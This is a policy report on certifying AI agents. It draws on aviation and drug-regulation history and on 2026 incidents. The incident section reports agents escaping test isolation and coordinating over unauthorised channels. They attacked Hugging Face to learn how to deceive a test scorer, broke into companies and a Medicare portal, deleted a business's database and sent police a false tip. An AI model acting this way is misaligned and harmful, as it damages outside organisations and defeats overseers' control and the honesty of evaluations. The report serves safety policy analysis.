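# Certification of AI agents after a major incident: triggers, design and obstacles up to 2028

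## What certification is and what AI agents are

Certification of AI agents is a proposed form of safety regulation in which an authorised body would examine an agent and formally state that it meets set requirements. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, accounts and permissions to take several steps towards a goal with little human direction. Governments already require certificates for airliners and many other products whose failure can kill people. It is still unclear which incidents could lead governments or markets to require certification of agents by the end of 2028, and how such a regime would work.

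### From a drafted email to an agent

A company might use an AI model to answer its suppliers. In the simplest arrangement, an employee pastes in a supplier's message about an unpaid invoice, the model drafts a reply, and the employee reads it, corrects it and sends it. A bad draft takes a minute to fix. If the company instead gives the model access to its mailbox and payments database, the model can open the message and the attached invoice, look up the supplier's record, enter the new bank details printed on the invoice and send a reply confirming the change. If nobody checks these steps and the invoice is forged, the company's next payment to that supplier goes to a thief.

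Both arrangements use the same model. In the second, the company added tools, an account and permissions, and stopped having an employee read the draft. An examiner who tested only the model would learn little about the harm this second arrangement can do. The agent's next step also depended on the invoice, which neither the model's developer nor the company wrote.

Many agents are also adaptive, meaning their behaviour can change after approval through new model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output), stored memory, instructions, tools or surroundings. The company in the example could add a tool for issuing refunds without telling the developer, and would then be running an agent that nobody had tested.

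How much AI agents can do in late 2026 varies a good deal with the type of work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests them on 240 whole freelance projects that human professionals had already completed, in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

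That figure was out of date in less than eight months, when the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. Anthropic released the model's successor, Fable 5.2, on 9 November 2026, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. Its product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives about 21% for both Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

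The index measures only usefulness, and only for some kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve dealing with other people, and their evaluators judge the files an agent hands over, so an agent could pass even if it did something reckless while producing them. Success on freelance projects also doesn't show that an agent would be dependable as an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

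Still, agents that complete two in five freelance projects are good enough for companies to trust them with real accounts. Anthropic reports that in its own testing Fable 5.2 worked for days on loosely defined engineering problems and coordinated hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand. No employee can read every step of such work, so a company's assurance must come largely from checks made beforehand and from limits on what the agent can access.

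### The information gap

A company choosing between two agents cannot easily tell which is safer. A demonstration covers a few runs, but a rare failure may take thousands to appear, and the developer keeps its testing records private. Economists call this an information asymmetry because the seller knows things about the product that the buyer cannot find out.

Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues made an early case for certification in *AI Certification* (2021). They borrow from management research a distinction between two kinds of hidden quality. Credence attributes, which for an AI system include fairness and resistance to rare threats, can be discovered only through repeated observation or at great cost. Potemkin attributes, such as how extensively a developer tested its system before release, can't be observed from outside. A certifier can make the repeated observations needed to assess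 credence attributes and request the internal records that reveal Potemkin attributes. This gives developers a reason to do better work, because a certificate earns them credit for efforts that customers would otherwise never notice.

The argument depends on the certificate being accurate, and Cihon and colleagues describe two ways it can fail. An examiner may certify a product that does not meet the criteria, or the product may meet every criterion while the criteria fail to serve their purpose. For example, an agent could earn a certificate for never sending customer data outside the company and then delete the data. To guard against the first failure, they recommend repeated assessment by independent assessors who gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. Methods for verifying the safety and security of AI systems were still under development in 2021, as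 they note.

The studies that Cihon and colleagues cite as evidence that certification changes behaviour come from outside AI. Research on ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, found that certified companies were more likely to have the required practices in place, and that companies with those practices had better environmental performance. These are correlations. Some studies also found that firms with higher revenues tend to put standards into practice rather than adopt them in name only, so part of the effect may be that well-resourced firms do better and also seek certificates. The findings are encouraging for agents, but a management standard for factories differs from a safety test for software that changes every few months.

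The argument is also incomplete as a case for compulsory certification. Buyers who care about safety can refuse to buy an agent without a certificate, so a voluntary scheme serves them well enough. But a supplier whose payment goes to a thief, or a patient whose medical record an agent alters, bought nothing and has nothing to refuse. The public's inability to judge agents matters most for such people, and protecting them is the stronger reason for a legal requirement. Cihon and colleagues note that mandatory programmes achieve higher compliance, although some studies find voluntary ones more cost-effective.

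### Certificates, licences, audits and accreditation

The law distinguishes between several terms that people often use interchangeably. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, organisation or person meets stated requirements. The Energy Star label on an efficient refrigerator is an example. The definition from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, also requires the body to be independent and the statement to be written. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, although companies often speak of being "ISO certified". Certification is based on conformity assessment, which is the tests, inspections and document reviews that determine whether a product meets the requirements. ISO's *Conformity assessment* gives blood tests as an example of testing and regular fire extinguisher checks as an example of inspection.

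A licence is legal permission to do something that is otherwise forbidden, such as driving. According to *Professional certifications and occupational licenses* (Cunningham, 2019), a licence from a government agency in the United States gives legal authority to work in an occupation, while a certification alone does not. Some US states call the credentials that teachers need "certifications", but the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts them as licences because a state government issues them and the law requires them for many teaching jobs. A licence may also depend on a certificate. Compulsory certification of agents would work this way, because a law would forbid some use of an agent unless the agent had a certificate.

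An audit is a systematic check of an organisation's records and practices against set criteria, such as an accountant's yearly examination of a charity's books. Its findings may or may not support a certificate. Accreditation is official recognition that an examining body is competent. For example, a patient cannot check the laboratory that analyses her blood, so an accreditation body checks it for her. Accreditation is often optional, and ISO cautions that a certifier without it is not necessarily a bad one.

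In a self-declaration, the supplier states that its own product conforms, with no outside examiner. StandardsPortal's *Conformity assessment approaches* lists this as the supplier's declaration of conformity. In the EU, the CE mark on many toys rests on such a declaration by the manufacturer. Sources disagree on whether this counts as certification. Cihon and colleagues speak of "self-certification" when the applicant is also the certifier, and they warn of the conflict of interest, while ISO's definition excludes the practice. A customer who reads that an agent is "certified" should therefore ask who certified it, since it may have been the seller.

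### How an airliner gets and keeps its approvals

Civil aviation uses nearly all of these instruments on one product. In the United States, a manufacturer presents its proposed aircraft to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and applies for a type certificate, which approves a design that every aircraft built must then match. The FAA then sets the requirements for this particular design, which its *How it Works* (2026) calls the certification basis. If the existing rules do not cover a feature of the aircraft, the FAA can write special conditions for it, or accept a different safety measure once the manufacturer has shown that it protects people equally well. The manufacturer then drafts plans setting out which test, analysis, inspection or simulation will demonstrate compliance with each regulation. The FAA evaluates those plans and sets the acceptance criteria in advance.

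Design review and testing follow. The manufacturer supplies engineering data and safety assessments and runs extensive ground and flight tests. FAA staff inspect the prototypes, check compliance first in detail and then for the aircraft as a whole, and oversee the flight tests. The manufacturer must correct any anomalies before the FAA issues the type certificate. According to the FAA, certification takes five to nine years for a new type and three to five for a changed version of an approved one. Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX, a changed version of an older 737, in January 2012 and received it in March 2017.

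An aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate as well as a type certificate before it may fly, as the textbook *Airworthiness* explains. The production certificate comes between the two, and the FAA audits the manufacturer's quality system for it. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, it lets the manufacturer build duplicates of the approved design and obtain airworthiness certificates for them without further proof. Each aircraft needs its own airworthiness approval, which under the federal regulations in the eCFR certifies that the aircraft conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. Airline pilots must also hold a licence, and to fly a large jet they need a rating for that type of aircraft.

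Oversight continues after delivery. US rules require a manufacturer to report certain kinds of failure and defect, such as fires caused by a system fault, within 24 hours of establishing that they occurred. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or limit the use of all of them. An airline may not fly an aircraft that doesn't comply with the directive. As a last resort, the FAA can suspend or revoke a certificate. In June 1979, it suspended the type certificate of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 for about five weeks after a crash in Chicago, grounding every DC-10 in the United States.

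### What agents would need

Airliner certification relies on aircraft in a fleet being nearly identical and on their design staying the same for years. Neither is true of AI agents. Anthropic released Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in 2026, and each customer connects the model to different accounts and tools. The product name also doesn't reliably identify the model that is running. When safeguards in Fable 5.2 flag a request about cybersecurity, Anthropic routes it in most Claude applications to an older model, Opus 4.8. An examiner would have to decide whether the certificate covers one model, both, or the whole system, including the customer's database.

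Other parts of the certification cycle besides scope need similar rethinking. Somebody has to decide what evidence would show that an agent is safe enough for a stated use, who examines it, who pays the examiner, and which changes would require a new approval. After approval, the system needs some counterpart to defect reports, airworthiness directives and suspended certificates. A certificate also needs force behind it, whether from a statute, an insurer or a large customer's purchasing rules.

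As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to require a certificate before a company may sell or run a general-purpose agent. Voluntary schemes exist, the US government reviews some of the strongest models before release, and US legislators have proposed outside verification of AI developers.

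## How accidents have led to certification laws

Governments have often started to require proof that a product is safe only after it has killed people. In the United States, a poisonous medicine killed people months before the passage of the law that first made manufacturers show a new drug was safe before selling it. The law that created the FAA followed a mid-air collision by two years. Accidents only partly explain such laws. In most cases, officials or legislators had already been working on reform for years, and an agency that could run the new system already existed.

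### Policy windows and focusing events

The usual explanation of this pattern comes from a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on US health and transport policy. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) summarises his model, in which policymaking consists of three mostly separate streams: the problems competing for politicians' attention, the proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics itself, including the national mood. A law becomes possible when someone joins the three by persuading willing politicians that a particular proposal solves a problem they are worried about. Kingdon called such an opportunity a policy window, and the people who try to use it policy entrepreneurs. Windows close quickly, which favours people who already have a draft ready.

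A policy window can open when statistics slowly worsen or after a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that moves a problem up the political agenda. Birkland's definition of a focusing event is narrower than Kingdon's. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes Birkland's definition, which requires the event to be sudden, fairly rare and harmful (or a sign of greater harm to come). Its damage must also fall on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public must learn of it at almost the same time. An airliner crash meets all these conditions. Road accidents kill far more people, but one or two at a time in different places, so they seldom have the same effect.

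Birkland calls such accidents *potential* focusing events, because nobody can tell beforehand how much political effect an accident will have. In his own research, he looked for that effect over the following two years. DeLeo and colleagues list some conditions that make a political effect more likely: the event is sudden and seemingly unforeseeable, the harm is severe or widespread, advocates define the problem in a way that points to a remedy, and the institutions in the field are suited to acting on it. They also cite research in which single accidents tended not to open a policy window, while repeated experience of the same problem did. Kingdon's interviews fit that finding, since his transport experts mentioned aviation accidents only in 1979, after a collision over San Diego in late 1978 and the DC-10 crash in Chicago.

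Even a very large event needs what Kingdon called an accompaniment, meaning an idea or worry that people already had. Birkland gives the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks, long before any commission had studied what went wrong, and conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years. The hijackers had carried weapons through airport screening and entered unlocked cockpits, yet the debate on aviation security spread to bomb detectors and checks on airport staff. The attacks let advocates of many older ideas argue for them again.

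A legislature's powers narrow the choice further. After the shootings at Columbine High School in 1999, Americans blamed guns, video games, parents and school budgets. The laws Congress then passed covered harsher penalties and money for school security, which it could easily legislate on.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law

In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug against streptococcal infections that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, and sent out 633 shipments. It did not test for toxicity, and no law required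 it to. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that 71 adults and 34 children died.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to search for the remaining bottles. They and other officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. They had legal grounds to do so because the label called the product an "elixir", which implied an alcoholic solution, and it contained no alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the FDA would have had no authority to ensure its recovery.

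Congress was already considering a drug bill, the original version of which Senator Royal Copeland had introduced on 12 June 1933. The most detailed account of the bill's progress is *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* by David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft it. It describes five years of resistance from makers of patent medicines, apple growers worried about limits on insecticide residues, and publishers who feared for their advertising income. Cavers writes that there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass; the fight was over which provisions would survive. If he is right, the deaths did not create the law, though they may have hurried it along, as Ballentine says they did.

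The poisonings changed what the 1938 Act contained. The drafters of 1933 had instructions to keep the FDA's existing role, which was to detect violations and act on them afterwards. Cavers thought a licensing system would have been politically impossible at the time, and he doubted whether the science was ready for a comprehensive one. He concedes that the poisonings may well have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills. After the deaths, Copeland introduced a short separate bill that prohibited the sale across state lines of any drug not generally recognised as safe, unless the government had issued a finding on it. The Senate passed that bill without debate. A fuller version from the House went into the main Act, which became law on 25 June 1938. From then on, a manufacturer had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and could go ahead if the FDA did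 not object within 60 days. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) notes that the agency had until then been mainly a policing body.

The elixir deaths led to that one provision, which might have prevented them, but they seem not to have influenced the rest of the bill. The same lobbies kept winning there. In March 1938, five months after the deaths became known, Congress left control of drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, a defeat for the bill's supporters. In June the House approved a clause on court review, sought by the apple growers, that the Secretary of Agriculture considered worse than keeping the old law. Negotiators from the two chambers later softened the clause.

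This history gives little support to the idea that an outraged public forces politicians to act. Newspapers and radio stations carried warnings about the elixir but hardly covered the bill. By Cavers's count, the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page once in five years, and then only because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. He suspected that only a small fraction of the public knew a new law had passed. The FDA's commissioner, however, immediately and openly used the deaths to argue for stronger powers.

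Carpenter and Sin, in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), use the 1938 Act to examine what they call the tragedy narrative of regulation. They observe that this narrative rivals the theory of regulatory capture, in which industries obtain the rules they want. According to *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), Carpenter and Sin doubted the narrative because scholars had repeated it so often that hardly anyone had tested it, and because a law following a crisis doesn't show how the two are connected. Carpenter later wrote a long history of the FDA, which documents how the agency's officials exploited opportunities to extend their influence, according to *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review in Reason. The 1938 record is consistent with that explanation but doesn't rule out public pressure, since Cavers was following the press and Congress and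 had no measure of what legislators heard from voters.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Thalidomide was a sedative from the West German company Chemie Grünenthal that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. It was sold in 46 countries until it was banned in November 1961, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. At least 10,000 children worldwide were born with malformations. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* reports about 5,000 affected children in West Germany, many of whom died young.

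The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster because the FDA had never approved the drug. But the company seeking approval had given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for clinical trials, and about 20,000 patients received them. *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* records 17 American cases of birth defects linked to the drug.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly over the price of medicines. His bill lacked support in the Senate, so in July 1962 he alerted the press to thalidomide to revive it. President Kennedy signed a heavily revised version on 10 October. Most of the provisions meant to increase price competition had been removed, as *Orphans in the Market* recounts, but the law made drug approval much stricter. According to FDA's *Part III Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments*, manufacturers now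 had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the agency gained tighter control of clinical trials and had to assess the efficacy of every drug introduced since 1938.

The 1962 requirement to prove efficacy had little to do with the harm thalidomide caused. The drug did relieve nausea, and the 1938 safety rule had already kept it off the American market. Congress had written the 1938 rule to address an earlier accident, whereas the 1962 law came from a bill that one senator had prepared for other reasons. That bill was failing until the thalidomide accident, after which Congress passed the parts it could agree on.

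### Aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. They were flying outside controlled airspace, where pilots relied on seeing each other. Congress first set up a temporary body to modernise the airways. In the spring of 1958 two collisions between airliners and military jets killed about 60 more people. The Federal Aviation Act followed on 23 August 1958. It moved the safety powers of two civil bodies into a single agency, the future FAA, and put it in charge of airspace that the armed forces had partly run for themselves. The government had been certifying aircraft since the 1920s, so the law strengthened an existing certifier. The sequence also supports the finding that opportunities to pass laws arise after repeated accidents.

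The Dalkon Shield was a contraceptive device that went on sale in the United States in 1971. It caused severe pelvic infections, and up to about 20 American women are reported to have died. The manufacturer stopped selling it in June 1974. At that time nobody had to show the government that a medical device was safe before selling it. In 1970 a government study group had found reports of more than 700 deaths connected with devices, most involving heart valves. It proposed sorting devices into classes by risk and requiring approval before sale only for the most dangerous. The Medical Device Amendments of May 1976 adopted that design and put the FDA in charge of it.

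In March 2010, French authorities withdrew breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) after discovering that the company had filled them with industrial silicone. Several hundred thousand women worldwide had received the implants. There is no established death toll, and the harm was mainly ruptures, inflammation and operations to remove the implants. The EU already required such products to be certified, and an approved examiner had certified PIP. EU officials had begun consulting on a revision of the device rules in 2008, before the scandal. They published a full proposal in 2012, and the EU adopted it in April 2017. The new rules tightened the requirements for clinical evidence and the supervision of examiners.

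The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, had a different result. Part of a reactor's fuel melted, but by all accounts nobody died. The lack of visible damage made it easier to dispute what the accident showed. Birkland found that the nuclear industry readily testified to Congress and presented the accident as proof that its layers of protection worked, whereas oil companies avoided testifying about the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill, which had produced pictures of oil-covered birds. The politics had also shifted before the accident, since by 1974 Congress had replaced an agency that promoted nuclear power with one that regulated it.

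In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), soon after a presidential commission had urged the industry to set and police its own standards. INPO sends teams of experienced staff to inspect each plant and reports its findings to the company's senior management. It can't withdraw an operating licence, but it has influence because another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them, so each utility has a reason to care how the others run their plants.

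### How long the laws took

The table below measures intervals from calendar month to calendar month. It includes the Boeing 737 MAX, whose first crash came in October 2018 and led to a US law on aircraft certification in December 2020.

| Event and starting month | Result | Months from event to result | Months from result to application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, October 1937 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 | 8 | 0 for new drugs; 12 for most other rules |
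| Thalidomide ban, November 1961 | Drug amendments, October 1962 | 11 | 0 for new drugs; years for drugs already on sale |
| Dalkon Shield sales halt, June 1974 | Medical Device Amendments, May 1976 | 23 | 0 for new high-risk devices; decades for some older types |
| Grand Canyon collision, June 1956 | Federal Aviation Act, August 1958 | 26 | 4 |
| First 737 MAX crash, October 2018 | Aircraft certification law, December 2020 | 26 | In stages |
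| PIP withdrawal, March 2010 | EU Medical Device Regulation, April 2017 | 85 | 49 |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | INPO, an industry body without a statute, December 1979 | 9 | Inspections began in 1980 |

The median time from accident to law is about two years for the six laws. The shortest intervals are the most misleading because they leave out work done before the accident. The 1938 Act took 60 months if counted from Copeland's first bill, and Kefauver's hearings began about three years before his amendments became law. The interval also depends on which event is chosen as the start. For Kefauver's amendments, it is only three months if counted from July 1962, when thalidomide became a political issue in Washington.

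How soon a law applied depended mostly on how much had to be built first. The drug laws and the 1976 device law gave new duties to an existing agency and applied at once to new products. Products already on the market took far longer. Some older types of high-risk device had still not gone through full approval thirty years after 1976. The EU regulation required every examiner to obtain a new authorisation and manufacturers to replace their certificates. It was due to apply in May 2020, but the EU postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. Later extensions gave makers of many existing devices until the end of 2027 or 2028.

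### Accidents that no certification law followed

On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car driving in automated mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. She was the first pedestrian killed by such a car, and her death received worldwide coverage. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state. Federal investigators blamed the safety operator, who had been looking at her phone, and criticised Uber's management of safety. In 2019 they recommended that the federal regulator require developers to submit safety assessments, and that the regulator evaluate them.

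In 2021 the regulator ordered companies to report crashes, but it did not create an approval system. US carmakers still declare for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards. When Herzberg died, Congress was already considering bills on automated cars, and the House had passed one the previous September. Their main purpose was to let companies put more such cars on the road. They would have required developers to file safety reports, but companies could have sold the cars without the government approving those reports. Kingdon's window opened to some extent, but the bills available at the time were not designed to create an approval system.

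On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, but investigators have not tied any death to the outage. CrowdStrike identified the fault within hours. A congressional subcommittee questioned one of its executives in September, and Microsoft began redesigning how security software connects to Windows. No country responded by requiring certification of such software. The EU adopted a law on the security of digital products that October, with conformity assessment as its central tool, but the European Parliament had approved the text in March, before the outage.

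### What separates the two groups

Five features might explain the difference. The entries below are judgements, and some are debatable. "Proposal ready" means that a plan for stronger approval or oversight was circulating before the event.

| Case | Identifiable victims | Clear cause | Proposal ready | Existing regulator | Industry support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly opposed |
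| Thalidomide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly opposed |
| Grand Canyon | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Airlines in favour |
| Dalkon Shield | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Mixed |
| PIP implants | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mixed |
| Three Mile Island | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uber in Tempe | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| CrowdStrike | No | Yes | In the EU | No | No |

Herzberg's death in Tempe gave the public a victim it could name, and few accidents have had a clearer cause than the CrowdStrike outage, but neither led to a law. Every case that did lead to one had an existing regulator, but so did Tempe. Industry support explains INPO, which the utilities built themselves. Statutes have passed without that support, although opponents had a good deal of influence over what the drug laws left out.

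Whether a proposal already existed before the accident fits the outcomes fairly well. The five cases that produced laws had at least part of one, and Tempe had none. CrowdStrike fits less well, because the EU had a proposal for digital products at the time. But the European Parliament had already approved it, so the outage did not cause that law. The pattern may be weaker than it looks, because people who study a successful law look for its origins and usually find some, while failed drafts are harder to trace. The elixir case also counts as "partly" only because a general drug bill existed, and the law's most important clause was new.

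The number of victims fits the outcomes at least as well. The Tempe crash killed one person and the CrowdStrike outage killed none, while the five laws followed events that killed or injured many people. Two cases in which no such law followed are too few to tell these explanations apart. Other disasters suggest that deaths alone are not enough. Balleisen and colleagues name mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises that may have produced no significant regulatory change in the United States. They also cite the acid rain programme of 1990 as a major regulation that no crisis preceded.

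The larger problem is that most of these cases are well known because a law followed. Balleisen and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own volume, which studies oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes that were typically followed by regulatory change. Cases selected this way can show how a crisis leads to a law but not how often. If five famous accidents led to certification and 95 similar ones led to nothing, the chance after any one of them would be 5%, but nobody could work that out from a list of the five. An unbiased estimate would require a list of all accidents above some level of harm, compiled without regard to what followed.

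These cases are therefore little help in forecasting whether a given accident will lead to a law, but they are more useful for forecasting when a law will come and what it will contain. All six laws took at least eight months, and most drew on plans that predated the accident. The main exception is the 1938 rule on new drugs, which Congress wrote and passed within nine months of the deaths, although five years earlier its supporters had thought they could not get anything like it.

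## Incidents involving AI agents and which could lead to certification

In 2026, AI agents broke into companies and a government website, deleted a business's database and sent police a false tip about a murder. Nobody appears to have died as a result. Most of the incidents happened while developers were testing their models, and many victims learned of them from the developer weeks or months later.

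### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. It intended to keep the agents off the internet, but they got online and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform and a limited amount of private data. They also took control of part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

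At OpenAI's request, two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and that 700 of these agents joined the attack.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data were safe. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, staff linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, and the company publicly admitted its part on 21 July, about a week after the attack peaked. One of its teams had noticed an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related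 outage in early July didn't understand what this meant.

OpenAI then delayed some training runs, tightened its monitoring and published a technical report on 26 August. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The EU's AI Office opened an investigation.

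The reason for the attack took longer to establish. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported on 22 July that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. In August, METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. An examiner who relied on the July explanation might have checked whether agents look up answers and missed the attempts to deceive the scorer.

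### Anthropic, Google and a shared tester

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. It began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the most serious, in which the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, the model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's infrastructure. In the third, an internal research model compromised one company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

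Six of the 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six came from a single exercise, so this average is a poor guide to how often any particular test would go wrong. Anthropic informed the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had noticed nothing.

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. After finding it, the company had widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. It also revised its explanation of the first three incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because the test environment had internet access by mistake while the models had been told that it had none. Six weeks later, it concluded that the models had also dismissed good evidence that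 their targets were real, and had recklessly kept trying to complete their tasks. A certifier who had to decide in August would have had only the July explanation, which calls for better test facilities, and not the later one, which calls for changes to the model itself.

In May, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during exercises run by an outside company, Irregular. In each case, Gemini stopped once it recognised that it had reached a real company. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported them, and said it had contacted the affected companies. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports Irregular's statement that the same security problems had led to incidents with other developers' models, and that it had notified the relevant developers in late July. The International Bar Association's *Artificial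 intelligence* reports that Meta's agents also hacked companies during tests.

On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. Unlike in the incidents where internet access was accidental, the testers had given the model access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

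### The Medicare statistics portal

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

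Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not tell the government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed an address that the agency running Medicare keeps for public tip-offs. Staff opened the email the following afternoon and confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government announced the breach on 24 September and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response.

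The political reaction was much larger than the damage. OpenAI apologised within a week and set up an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It considered the incident more important for exposing how poorly prepared the government was than for its immediate effects. On 10 November the government promised an AI safety regulator, according to The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026). The plan includes significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Legislation is due in 2027.

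### A deleted database and a false police tip

The other two cases did not involve hacking exercises. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running a Claude model, took seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, noticed at once and published an account within days, and the hosting provider later recovered the data. PocketOS was a paying customer using a product on general sale, so this case is the closest to what a product certificate would cover.

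On 18 July a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Wilson (2026) reports in *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* that the message went into a spam folder. Anthropic informed the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Two days later it published a review of similar behaviour, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The review describes several kinds of unintended action, some on federal, state and local agency websites, and Anthropic judged their real-world effect minimal. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that Claude models had also filed visa forms and that the White House now requires disclosure of such events.

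The dates show how much the public's knowledge depended on the developers. All are from 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | When the victim learned of the agent's role | When the public did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | April | At once | Within days |
| Hugging Face | Peak 11–13 July | By 21 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three | From April | 27 July (two of three reached) | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | By 9 September | 9 September |
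| Gemini and three companies | May | No date given | 18 September |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | 11 September | 24 September |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | 7 October | 9 October |

Only PocketOS and Hugging Face detected the damage themselves. The true number of incidents is probably higher, because this list omits any intrusion that the victim did not notice if the developer has not searched its records.

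### Two cases where the agent was not the clear cause

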